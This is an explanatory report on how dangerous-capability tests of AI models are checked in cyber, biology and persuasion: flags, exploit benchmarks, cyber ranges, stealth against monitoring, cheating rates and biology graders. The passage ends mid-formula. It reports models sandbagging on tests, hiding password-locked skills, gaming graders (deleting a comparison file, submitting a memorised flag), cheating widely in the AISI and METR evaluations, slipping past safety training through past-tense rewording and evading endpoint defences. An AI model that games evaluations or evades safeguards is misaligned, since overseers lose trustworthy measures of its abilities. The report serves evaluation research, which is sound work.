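# How automatic checking differs across the cyber, biological and persuasion risks of AI

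## What it means to check a dangerous capability automatically

A dangerous capability test measures whether an AI system can do something that could cause serious harm, or help a person do it. AI developers run these tests before they release a new model, and government bodies such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute run their own. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the usual subjects: cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge that can be used for good or harm; psychological manipulation; AI research; and autonomy that makes loss of control more likely.

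Every test for a dangerous capability needs a way to tell success from failure, which is much easier for some cyber, biological and persuasion tasks than for others. A program can often confirm within seconds that a break-in worked. A biological plan may look sound on paper and still fail in the laboratory, so the decisive check can take weeks of lab work. Measuring whether an argument persuades requires observing its effect on people. A tester who can check ten thousand attempts overnight will find things that a tester who can check only forty will miss, so the ease of checking may affect how dangerous a model appears to be.

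### From a worry to a score

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful*, describe how to turn a general fear into a measurable threshold. They start with the decision that the test will inform, such as whether to release a model. They then work out who might do harm and how (the threat model), which skill that person would need from the AI system, and the level at which the skill becomes dangerous. In their worked example, the fear is that software developers without security training might attack critical infrastructure. They narrow this to insiders who already work at such a site, choose the skill of moving from one computer to others inside a network, and set the threshold at code that does this and causes damage in 10 per cent of tries. Experts should agree on the threshold while they design the test, because a dispute over its meaning does far more harm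 once the results are in.

The ground truth of a test is the fact it should establish, such as whether the attack worked, the laboratory step succeeded or the person changed their mind. The grader is whatever produces a verdict on an attempt, which may be a program, a language model, an expert, a laboratory assay or a trial with human participants. Graders often record a proxy measure that is easier to obtain than the ground truth, such as a quiz score in place of success in the laboratory. In a capture-the-flag task, a common format in cyber security, the task designer hides a string of text (the flag) behind a weakness in some software, and a program compares the string the model submits with the correct one.

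### Why the score belongs to a configuration

Any test of a model is a test of a configuration, which includes the model, its prompt, its tools, the surrounding software and the limit on computing time. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) points out that changing the procedure or the scoring rule changes the rate of harmful output even when the model stays the same, so the rate is not a property of the model, though people often write as if it were. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, argue similarly that a published claim about what a model can do is only a claim about one testing configuration if it doesn't explain how the testers drew out the capability. They also found that articles rarely give this explanation. Among full-text articles on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, only 21.2 per cent disclosed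 whether this reasoning was on or off.

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a score can change. The researchers tested one freely available model on capture-the-flag tasks from a competition for high school students, and let the system improve without outside help. It could make more attempts, take more steps within each attempt, rewrite its own prompt after a failure, revise its working procedure, or train further on its own successes. Only further training changes the model itself. With eight hours on a single high-end AI chip, performance rose by more than 40 per cent relative to the baseline.

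Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do by methods such as search, which involves trying many configurations or attempts and keeping those that the grader scores highest. The elicitation gap is the difference between the capability that a test brings out and what the same model could show with more effort. This gap can be large. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* reports that research has found gains from these techniques comparable to multiplying the computing power used in training by five to twenty. The gap can also persist after release, and *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have sometimes drawn hidden abilities out of models long afterwards. The paper studies the problem by training models to conceal a skill until someone supplies a password, so that the experimenters know what is there to find, which nobody knows with an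 ordinary model.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

A model can therefore fail an attempt for many reasons other than lacking the capability. The prompt may have been clumsy, a necessary tool may have been absent, or the tester may have stopped too soon. The model may have refused, which a simple pass-or-fail score does not distinguish from inability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions that putting a harmful request into the past tense can get around safety training. A model may also recognise a test and underperform on purpose.

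A reproduced success shows that the model can do the task under at least one configuration, unless the grader made a mistake.

How much a failed test proves depends on how likely the test was to succeed against a dangerous model. Kaur gives the example of a tester who wants to know whether a model gives harmful output once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. A run of 520 independent prompts with no harmful output multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, which is very weak evidence. If the rates in question are one in 100 and one in 200, the same result cuts those odds roughly fourteenfold. With a procedure that succeeds 90 per cent of the time against a dangerous model and 10 per cent of the time against a safe one, a single failure cuts the odds that the model is dangerous ninefold. These rates are illustrative and nobody has measured them for a real procedure, but a tester would need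 to know them before treating a failure as reassuring. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concluded in 2025 that tests in general could not yet rule out a given harmful capability. Its successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, calls for every evaluation report to state the version of the system, the environment, the elicitation procedure and the criteria for success. Readers need at least these details to judge how much a failure proves.

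### What makes a task checkable

A search can keep its best attempts only if a grader can identify them. Checkability is how cheaply, quickly, accurately and repeatably a grader can establish the ground truth. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei breaks the idea into five properties. A task has objective truth if everyone agrees on what a good solution is. It is fast to verify if checking a solution takes a few seconds, and scalable to verify if a grader can check many solutions at once. It has low noise if the verdicts closely match the quality of the solutions, and continuous reward if the grader can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Wei's example of a problem with all five properties is finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven smaller ones. Any arrangement is quick to measure, and a smaller outer hexagon is always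 better.

Jason Wei derives what he calls verifier's law from these properties. He claims that the ease of training an AI system to solve a task "is proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. His main evidence is that almost all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years were easy to verify and that AI systems have since solved most of them. This is weaker support than the word "law" suggests because, as he notes, a benchmark without the first four properties would have struggled to become popular, so the record includes few of the tasks that would best test the law. The law is also about training, whereas testers looking for dangerous capabilities often leave the model unchanged and search over prompts, tools and attempts. The properties still apply, because such a search also needs a verdict on each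 attempt.

Continuous reward, which gives credit for partial success, deserves attention in danger testing. Gekker and colleagues point out that a model that carries out nine tenths of an attack correctly but fails at the last step scores zero under a pass-or-fail rule. That incomplete attack could still be very useful to a human attacker who can finish it. Some test designers therefore divide a task into sub-tasks and give credit for each.

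Four further properties matter when the capability is dangerous. The most obvious is the price per verdict, which is different from speed. A scarce expert may judge an answer in only ten minutes but charge heavily for it, while a computer can run all night for very little money. An article from MIT Sloan on the paper *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes how, in ordinary software work, AI systems produce code faster than people can review it, and the code often ships anyway.

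Automatic checking also depends on whether the tester can reset the test and run it again. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2025), gives as the first requirement for a task on which an AI system can practise that the environment be "resettable". Wei and colleagues contrast a program on the attacker's own computer, which the attacker can copy and probe indefinitely, with a login page that locks the account after several wrong guesses. The security researcher Sean Heelan makes a similar distinction in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. Some problems allow the agent to do the whole search offline, before anyone uses the solution, while others force it to search in the real environment, where one wrong move can end the operation for good. Tests on laboratory samples and human participants are also hard to reset, because the test uses up the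 sample and participants remember what they saw.

A check on a dangerous capability must also be legal and ethical, a requirement that a list written for mathematics and programming can leave out. The most direct way to learn whether a model can cripple a hospital's network is to let it attack one, but testers build a simulated network instead. For biology they work with a harmless organism, and for persuasion they choose a topic on which a changed opinion hurts nobody. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* observes that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities may be too sensitive to share, and this makes it harder for outsiders to repeat a result.

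Each of these substitutions makes the test a less direct measure of the danger. How well a measurement represents the danger of concern is called its construct validity, which is separate from noise. A grader can be right every time about whether the model found the flag, but finding it may still be weak evidence that the model could carry out a real attack. Gekker and colleagues found tasks in a well-known security competition that mostly exercise general computer science, such as finding a path through a maze. They also describe a dilemma over internet access. If testers cut it off, the test no longer resembles what a real attacker does; if they leave it on, the model may look up a published weakness, and the testers don't learn whether it could have discovered one. Kaur borrows the standard for such cases from medicine, where a cheap measurement in a drug trial supports a claim about patients'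 health only if it predicts that outcome in the population concerned.

### Who does the checking

People call a task checkable without saying who does the checking, and it makes a large difference.

An agent (a model that works in steps through software tools) can check its own work during an attempt. For example, it can run code, see an error and try something else. Heelan, who had two models write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program), says that this check must be accurate and fast and must not involve a human. A reliable signal that tells the agent whether its answer is correct is called oracle feedback.

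The evaluator usually checks the attempt afterward and can use things the agent never saw, such as an answer key or a panel of experts. A multiple-choice exam is the clearest example, because the examiner can mark it instantly but the candidate leaves without knowing which answers were right.

Someone who would misuse the model has their own way to check its output, which differs from the evaluator's and doesn't depend on it. In cyber security this check tends to be good, because a person who breaks into a system gains access or information they did not have before. Wei and colleagues call this clear signal a strong verifier. A novice with a written laboratory plan is much less able to check it, because a sound plan and a plausible mistake can look alike on paper. The AI Security Institute therefore distinguishes kinds of malicious actors partly by their expertise in assessing a model's outputs.

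Mixing up these checks can make a score too high or too low. Some tests count a question as solved if any one of five attempts is right. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that developers report such results for some tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The evaluator can use the answer key to pick out the correct attempt, but a novice without the key has five answers, perhaps four of them wrong, and no way to choose between them. The same score would be fair for a burglar trying five keys in a lock, because the burglar can see which one opens it. A score can be too low when a tester allows only one blind attempt at something a real attacker could repeat until it worked. The European Union's Code of Practice for AI, as summarised by the Future of Life Institute, asks developers to use elicitation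 methods that match the capabilities of potential misusers. That should include matching their ability to tell a good answer from a bad one.

### Three harmless cases

The definition is easier to judge on a harmless task such as sudoku, which comes close to the ideal. A machine can check a completed grid for repeated digits in a fraction of a second, and checking a million grids costs almost nothing. Nobody disputes the result, a spoiled grid is easily replaced, and the solver can run the same check as the examiner. Sudoku is weak only on continuous reward, although counting the broken rules gives a rough ranking. Its construct validity depends on what one wants to know, because it perfectly tests whether a system can solve sudokus, but whether it tests intelligence is debatable.

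A program with a test suite, a set of inputs paired with the outputs they should produce, looks almost as good. The tests run quickly, the programmer can start again from a saved copy, and the share of tests passed gives a partial score. But a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody thought of. *The Verification Horizon*, a paper on rewards for coding agents, argues that every verifier is only a proxy for what the person wanted, and that training a model against the proxy widens the gap between the two. Gekker and colleagues cite a debugging task with a fast, inexpensive and repeatable check, which compared the system's output with a certain file. The system deleted the file, submitted an empty string and received a nearly perfect score.

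Jason Wei gives the example of a claim that people should eat only bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose this in five seconds, but it would take years to learn whether the diet benefits people in general. A trial would do badly on most of the nine properties. Participants differ in many other ways, so the results would be noisy and the trial would have to be large and expensive. Participants couldn't go back and spend the same years on a different diet. An ethics board might stop the trial if people fell ill. Weight after six weeks would be quicker to measure, but a diet can do well on that proxy and still shorten lives. Participants could report immediately whether they felt better, but their reports would be almost useless for judging the diet.

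### Preparing the answer in advance

How easily an answer can be checked depends partly on preparation. A proposed answer to a competition mathematics problem may be hard to assess from scratch but trivial to assess with the answer key at hand. Jason Wei describes such keys and test suites as research done ahead of time. If preparing the key takes time K and comparing one answer with it takes time c, then n verdicts take K + nc, an average of K/n + c each. Two days spent writing a key is a lot of work to check one attempt, but very little per attempt when spread over ten thousand. Capture-the-flag tasks also rely on preparation, since the author plants the flag and so knows the correct answer in advance.

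Answer keys have limits. Some questions have too many right answers for a complete list. Wei's example is "Name a Dutch soccer player", where a list of famous players would help but verification would still take work in many cases. A key also requires somebody to know the answer already, so it suits a test of known weaknesses better than a test of whether a model can discover new ones. Answers can also leak into training data. Gekker and colleagues describe a model that wrote out a command and its expected output, including the flag, without ever touching the file in question. The model had evidently seen the challenge in training, and the grader passed it because the flag matched the key.

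An answer key lets an evaluator check a model's answer with little effort, but it does not help a misuser who has only the model's answer.

### When checking is the harder part

Checking a result is not always easier than producing it. Jason Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. Sometimes checking is much harder. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Multiplying two very large primes instantly produces a number with exactly two prime factors, but there is no known quick way to confirm this from the product alone. The intuition that checking is easier owes much to a class of problems called NP. Computer scientists define that class by how easy its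 solutions are to check, so it is not evidence that checking is easier in general.

The prime number example also suggests that the objection is weaker when a claim comes with evidence that is easy to check. If the person who made the product hands over the two factors, the stranger can confirm the claim in a moment. A working break-in is evidence of this kind, so a machine can confirm the claim "this model got into this system." The claim that a program has no weakness comes with no such evidence, because the checker would have to rule out every possible attack, including those that a clever opponent has worked to hide. Danger tests involve claims of this second kind too, such as "no configuration of this model could get in," which a machine can't confirm.

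The objection also applies when the grader is a language model with only its own reasoning to rely on. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that language models are often less accurate at verifying answers than at solving the same tasks, across multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems. *Hard2Verify* (2025) seems to find the reverse in advanced mathematics. When three models checked their own solutions step by step, the share of steps they judged correctly, by the standard of human annotators, was consistently higher than the share they had got right. However, a checker that approved every step would agree with the annotators on exactly the steps that were right, so its score would equal the solving rate. Exceeding that rate shows only that a model checks better than one that approves everything, not that it is a reliable grader. The two results can both be true, and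 neither supports relying on a language model to judge a dangerous capability without some outside evidence.

Cyber tests can often get that evidence by running the attack and observing the result, while biology and persuasion tests need a laboratory or people. The table compares the three domains on each property, using the check closest to the ground truth rather than quicker proxies such as quizzes.

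| Property | Cyber | Biology | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Usually plain: access or no access | Plain once the experiment is over | Depends on what counts as a changed mind |
| Speed | Seconds to minutes | Days to months | Minutes for a survey, weeks for lasting change |
| Scale | Many copies at once | As many as staff and benches allow | As many as one can recruit |
| Low noise | Low in a well-built task | Steps can fail for unrelated reasons | High for one person, lower in large groups |
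| Continuous reward | Mostly pass or fail, with milestones | Partial credit by step or yield | Graded opinion scales |
| Price per verdict | Close to nothing once the task exists | High | Moderate, paid per participant |
| Reset | Easy in simulation, poor on live networks | New materials each time | New people each time |
| Legal and ethical | Fine in simulation, not on strangers' systems | Harmless stand-ins only | Consent, and limits on topic and deception |
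| Construct validity | Puzzle against defended target | Stand-in task against real weapon | Stated opinion against later behaviour |

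## Cyber tests and the results a machine can confirm

Most cyber attacks end in an event that a computer can record, such as the opening of a protected file, so a tester who controls the computer can write a short program to look for it. Testers mostly use four checks of this kind. They compare a submitted flag with the correct one, run an exploit and watch its effect, give a program the same input before and after a repair, or count the steps a model completes in a long attack. All four are quick, but they differ in how much a tester can learn from a pass about a real break-in.

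### Flags

In a capture-the-flag task, a model gets a description and some starting files, and has to recover a hidden string called the flag. Guessing is impractical if the flag is long enough, because sixteen random lower-case letters and digits can form about 8 × 10²⁴ strings.

A pass proves that the model obtained the flag. Unless the model remembered the flag from training, a pass usually also means that it exploited the task's vulnerability. But a model may find a way in that the designer never noticed. That is still real hacking, though it may not test the skill the designer wanted to measure.

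The AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a suite of narrow tasks like these at four levels of difficulty. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the number of tasks as 95. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the lowest level suits a technical person with little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst, and the highest normally takes at least ten years of experience. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level task. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model succeeded on 73 per cent of attempts at that level. Digital Watch gives 71.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview. The order of the two models means little, since the 2.8-point gap between them is smaller than the 4.4-point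 difference between the two reports' scores for Mythos Preview.

By May 2026 the suite was running short of difficult tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* records that Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert about eight hours or more, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI lifted a cap on computing. Even an accurate grader can't rank models that pass everything. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) says the institute also moved on from adapting public capture-the-flag competitions because they lacked realism and complexity and poorly represented defenders' monitoring.

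### Exploits and crashes

A tester can also run the model's exploit against the vulnerable program in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the attack from spreading. The grader then looks for an effect that ordinary use could not produce. Afterwards the tester replaces the sandbox with a new one.

ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, grades this kind of attack by how far the model gets. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. At the lowest levels, the model reaches the faulty code and reproduces a crash. At higher levels, it can read and write the program's memory freely, then redirect the program's execution, and at the top level it can run any code. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, applied the benchmark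 to a Chinese model that its developer planned to release for anyone to download. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent overall but never reached the top level, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. If the benchmark had checked only the top level, Kimi K3 would have scored zero, the same as a model that could not trigger any of the flaws.

Reaching the top proves that a model can use a known flaw in a particular version of the program to take control of it. It doesn't prove that the model could have found the flaw, because the benchmark supplies it. A real attacker would usually also have to defeat the further layers of isolation that Chrome puts around V8.

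A crash alone doesn't show that a model has triggered a particular flaw, because programs crash for many reasons. CyberGym, another public benchmark, therefore runs the model's input on two versions of a program, one from before its maintainers fixed a certain flaw and one from after. The input passes if it crashes only the unrepaired version. If it crashes both, it has triggered a problem that the repair didn't address. The repair serves as an answer key that takes little extra work to produce, because the maintainers had already written it for their own reasons.

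A pass is good evidence that the model triggered the intended flaw, provided the two versions differ in little besides the repair. It doesn't show whether an attacker could use the flaw to do more than stop the program. The rule also rejects any input that crashes both versions, even though that input may have exposed a flaw nobody has reported. This matters in practice because *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of simulated networks from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, found that AI agents could identify vulnerabilities outside the benchmark's own list.

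### The Last Ones

A real intrusion combines many such steps across many computers. Evaluators test this in cyber ranges, simulated networks where they can safely run and score a long attack. AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a company network of about twenty computers in four subnets, or sections. Experts built a chain of 32 steps into it, from first looking around to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the chain.

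The model starts with a foothold inside the network and may use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI records how many of the 32 steps it completes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that the model learns whether it has completed the whole task but gets no signal about partial progress, so the evaluator can measure progress in much more detail than the model can.

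In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported GPT-5.5's first result a few weeks later. In May, AISI published figures for a newer checkpoint (a version saved later in development) of Mythos Preview. It also raised GPT-5.5's count by one without explaining why.

| Reported | Model | Runs completed | Average steps | Source |
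|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | AISI |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 | AISI |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | – | Axios |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | – | AISI |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – | AISI |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 | UK AISI and CAISI |
| July 2026 | Strongest closed American models | 6 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 | UK AISI and CAISI |

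Three successes in only ten runs are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A gap between two and three completed runs is therefore no evidence of a real difference, and even the jump from three to six could be partly luck. The noise here comes from the model, which behaves differently from run to run, so an accurate grader can't remove it.

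The step count gives credit for unfinished runs, but it is a rough measure of progress. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. Moving from step 11 to step 17 may therefore be much easier than moving from step 22 to step 28.

It is also hard to tell why a model stopped. The open model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI says that the record of steps can't show whether such a model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost its way in a long task. The problem was sharper on AISI's other range of that period, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed that range in April, but it had got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the failure revealed very little about its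 ability to attack industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint later completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

A completed run of The Last Ones shows that a model can attack a small, weakly defended network by itself, once somebody has told it to and given it a way in. Its designers guaranteed that a route existed, included no defenders or defensive software, and did not penalize a model for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded in April that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview would get into a well-defended system.

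### Stateful and non-stateful environments

AISI can run The Last Ones ten times because it can reset the network, which an intruder in a real company cannot do. Wei and colleagues call an environment non-stateful if the attacker can return it to its starting condition or has several identical copies. In a stateful environment, earlier actions have lasting effects that change what happens next, as when a website blocks an address that has sent it suspicious requests. In their model of an attack, the attacker may repeat the whole attempt *k* times in a non-stateful environment but can make only one attempt (*k* = 1) in a stateful one.

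If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 0.3, roughly Mythos Preview's first result on The Last Ones, making ten attempts instead of one raises that chance from 30 to 97 per cent.

The relevant figure depends on what the attacker wants. Someone set on one particular hospital may get only one try. A criminal willing to rob any of ten similar companies has ten tries, because a lockout at one company protects only that company. The 97 per cent figure assumes that all ten are as weakly defended as the range, so it is an illustration rather than a forecast.

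Attackers can also partly get around the limit by practising. Wei and colleagues describe an attacker who gathers information about a target, builds a copy that behaves the same way, and improves the agent on the copy before the one real attempt. The preparation is non-stateful even though the attack is stateful, and how much it helps depends on how closely the copy matches the target.

The word "stateful" has a second meaning in this literature. McFadyen and colleagues use it for any task in which the environment persists between the agent's actions. By that definition, a capture-the-flag task is stateful even if the tester can restore it in seconds. The number of times an attacker can try depends on the other meaning, which is based on whether the environment can be reset.

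### Defended networks and stealth

Since April AISI has built harder ranges, the hardest so far being Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as a simulated research company whose network has three separately managed parts, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that watches individual computers for attacks. AISI planted no route to the goal, so there are no preset steps to count, and the final check is much like a flag. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that a model passed if it supplied the correct password hash (a scrambled form of a password, which can itself work as a credential) for an administrator's account in the research network.

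In results published in December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while a typical GPT-6 Astra success took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Nearly all of that time and money went on the attempts, because checking the hash takes only a moment.

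Every one of those hashes was correct, but the runs did not test quite what AISI had planned. An error in setting up the range gave the models access to protected internal systems from the start, so they could skip breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also switched off one group of Windows security features because they worked badly inside the simulation. Neither fact affects whether a hash matches. Both came to light because people examined the runs and the range. AISI now plans to test from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

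Zero Energy shows that a range can include automatic defences, but it had nobody on duty to notice the intruder and shut it out. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who said that the results give no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But many companies have no such team, and Haigh also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees.

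Stealth is hard to score because it depends on who is watching. A program can easily count the alerts that an attack sets off, but an alert only helps if someone reads it in time. Detection products also differ in what they flag. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a test in which the institute's engineers ran several models on a staging copy of their own research platform, with the same monitoring as the real one. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity, while a more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials. Whether the agents passed a stealth test would therefore have depended on which system scored it.

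The limited evidence suggests that models up to mid-2026 were not very stealthy. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites an NCSC assessment from March 2026 that attacks by models at the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange* found that agents could alter their attacks to get past the defences on individual computers, but still left warning signs under pressure from defenders. This is stronger evidence than noise in a range like The Last Ones, where a model has no reason to be quiet. But both pieces of evidence predate the Astra models.

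A full test would need a security team on duty throughout each run, typically fifteen hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. The team would also learn from every attack. The tester can restore the computers overnight, but the defenders would still remember earlier runs. A test with live defenders therefore loses one of the main advantages that cyber tests have over laboratory and human trials, which is that they can be repeated from the same starting conditions.

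### Where a person has to judge

Attackers often get into a network by deceiving someone who works there, which security specialists call social engineering. Checking the result is easy to automate, since a computer can record whether an employee typed a password into a fake page. Running the test is harder because it needs an employee, preferably one who doesn't know about it, so the limits on consent and deception in research on people apply.

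AISI's ranges avoid the problem by leaving people out. The Last Ones begins after the first break-in, and Zero Energy has no real users, as Help Net Security notes. Even a model that completes both every time could be good or bad at deceiving a receptionist. A tester could have another language model play the receptionist, but the result would mainly show whether one model can fool another.

When a model produces a report of a new software vulnerability, there is no planted flag or repaired version to check it against. Somebody who knows the software has to decide whether the behaviour is a flaw, whether an attacker could use it, and how serious it would be.

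AISI's exercise on its own platform shows how much work it can take to check the problems a model reports. The engineers first had models read the source code and list problems. This approach took the least effort to set up and produced the most reports marked "high" or "critical", but it ended up using the most human time because sorting the reports took the judgement of the most experienced staff. An experienced engineer found that many of the problems were less serious than the model had suggested, or that nobody could exploit them in practice. Some were compromises that the engineers had chosen deliberately, and other parts of the code already guarded against some of the rest.

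The engineers got clearer results when they had a model attack the running system. They gave an agent an ordinary researcher's access and told it to reach information that a researcher should not be able to read. One model found a five-step attack that worked, using less than £150 of computing. Retrieving the forbidden data proves that the flaw is usable, which a written report cannot do by itself. Asking for a working demonstration is therefore a good way to make a vulnerability report checkable, at least for flaws that a tester can safely exploit. People must still judge how much the flaw matters and how to fix it.

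These engineers were checking their own system, which they knew well and had every reason to protect. The maintainer of a public software project may have less time and may receive reports from many strangers. Many plausible reports are a burden to that maintainer even if some are right, because the maintainer has to check them to find out which.

### When the score depends on how one counts cheating

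Wei and colleagues write that cyber security tasks "inherently have perfect verifiers". This is roughly true of a real intrusion, which either succeeds or fails, but less true of a test, because the model may satisfy the grader without doing the task. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

The clearest measurement of how much cheating can matter comes from general software tasks. METR, a research non-profit, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In June 2026, METR tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software (METR, 2026). METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting bugs in the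 test environment or using strategies that the task forbids.

METR then had to decide what to do with those attempts, and calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | – |

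The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though all three come from the same attempts by the same model. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Excluding the cheating makes the estimate this imprecise because it removes all the data for several of the long tasks, and METR had few of those to begin with. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are at least 16 hours long, so a few verdicts on the longest tasks can change the result substantially.

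None of the three treatments measures the model's true ability. Counting a cheating attempt as a success credits the model with an ability it hasn't shown, but counting it as a failure understates what the model can do if it could have done the task honestly. Leaving the attempt out avoids both mistakes only if the tasks the model cheated on were otherwise typical, and the missing long tasks suggest that they were not. Any cheating that METR didn't detect also counts as a success in every row.

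METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol might have produced a different spread. It did not treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. METR instead used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

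## Biology tests and the need for laboratory work

Every biology test measures a substitute for the dangerous outcome, because biology has no equivalent of the cyber range. Making a dangerous pathogen (a microbe or virus that causes disease) to find out whether a model's help was good enough would create the hazard that the tester hopes to prevent. It would also break the law in most countries, and no ethics board would let anyone measure the last step, harm to people.

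The substitutes vary greatly in cost. A program can mark a multiple-choice question for almost nothing. A written laboratory plan needs a grader that can understand it, an in silico task (one done wholly on a computer) needs a purpose-built environment, and expert review needs time from scarce specialists. The most expensive check is a laboratory trial in which people do the physical work with harmless materials.

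### Multiple-choice questions

The questions in the Virology Capabilities Test are about fixing laboratory procedures that have gone wrong, and the candidate must pick out every true statement from a list. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested models on questions of this type with 4 to 10 statements each, so the chance of guessing correctly ranged from 1 in 16 to 1 in 1,024. (Dual-use work can serve either research or harm.) They cite an earlier result in which the leading model beat 94 per cent of expert virologists on this test.

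A high score on a biology test is good evidence that a model knows a lot about laboratory work, but weaker evidence that it could help someone do that work. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, note that a model can find the right answer to a multiple-choice question by ruling out the wrong ones. A novice with a failed experiment has no list of options, and must first notice the problem and describe it well enough to ask about it.

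Biology benchmarks have the same problem as AISI's narrow cyber tasks, which the best models now pass. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that testers no longer learn anything new from many of the benchmarks' tasks. Recent gains came mostly on the difficult tasks, which researchers think matter most for real-world risk.

### Written answers and laboratory plans

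An open question is closer to what a person would type into a chatbot, but it has many acceptable answers. Testers therefore write a rubric listing what a good answer should contain, and have a language model grade each answer against it.

Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, tested automatic grading at RAND, an American research institute. They asked 11 language models factual questions and had them write protocols (step-by-step instructions) for common laboratory techniques. GPT-4 and Claude Opus 3 scored highest, and models with better general reasoning tended to do better. In preliminary checks, the automatic grader reached "parity with human experts" when both used the same rubrics. The researchers say they need a more rigorous study of its accuracy before drawing firm conclusions. They also report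 trouble writing rubrics that deal properly with the order of steps, which matters because a protocol can contain every correct step and still fail if two are in the wrong order.

Parity can mean several things. Two graders can give the same average score while disagreeing about many individual protocols, so a tester also needs to measure agreement answer by answer. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, who worked on such tests at AISI, use Krippendorff's alpha:

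α = 1 − D_o / D_e

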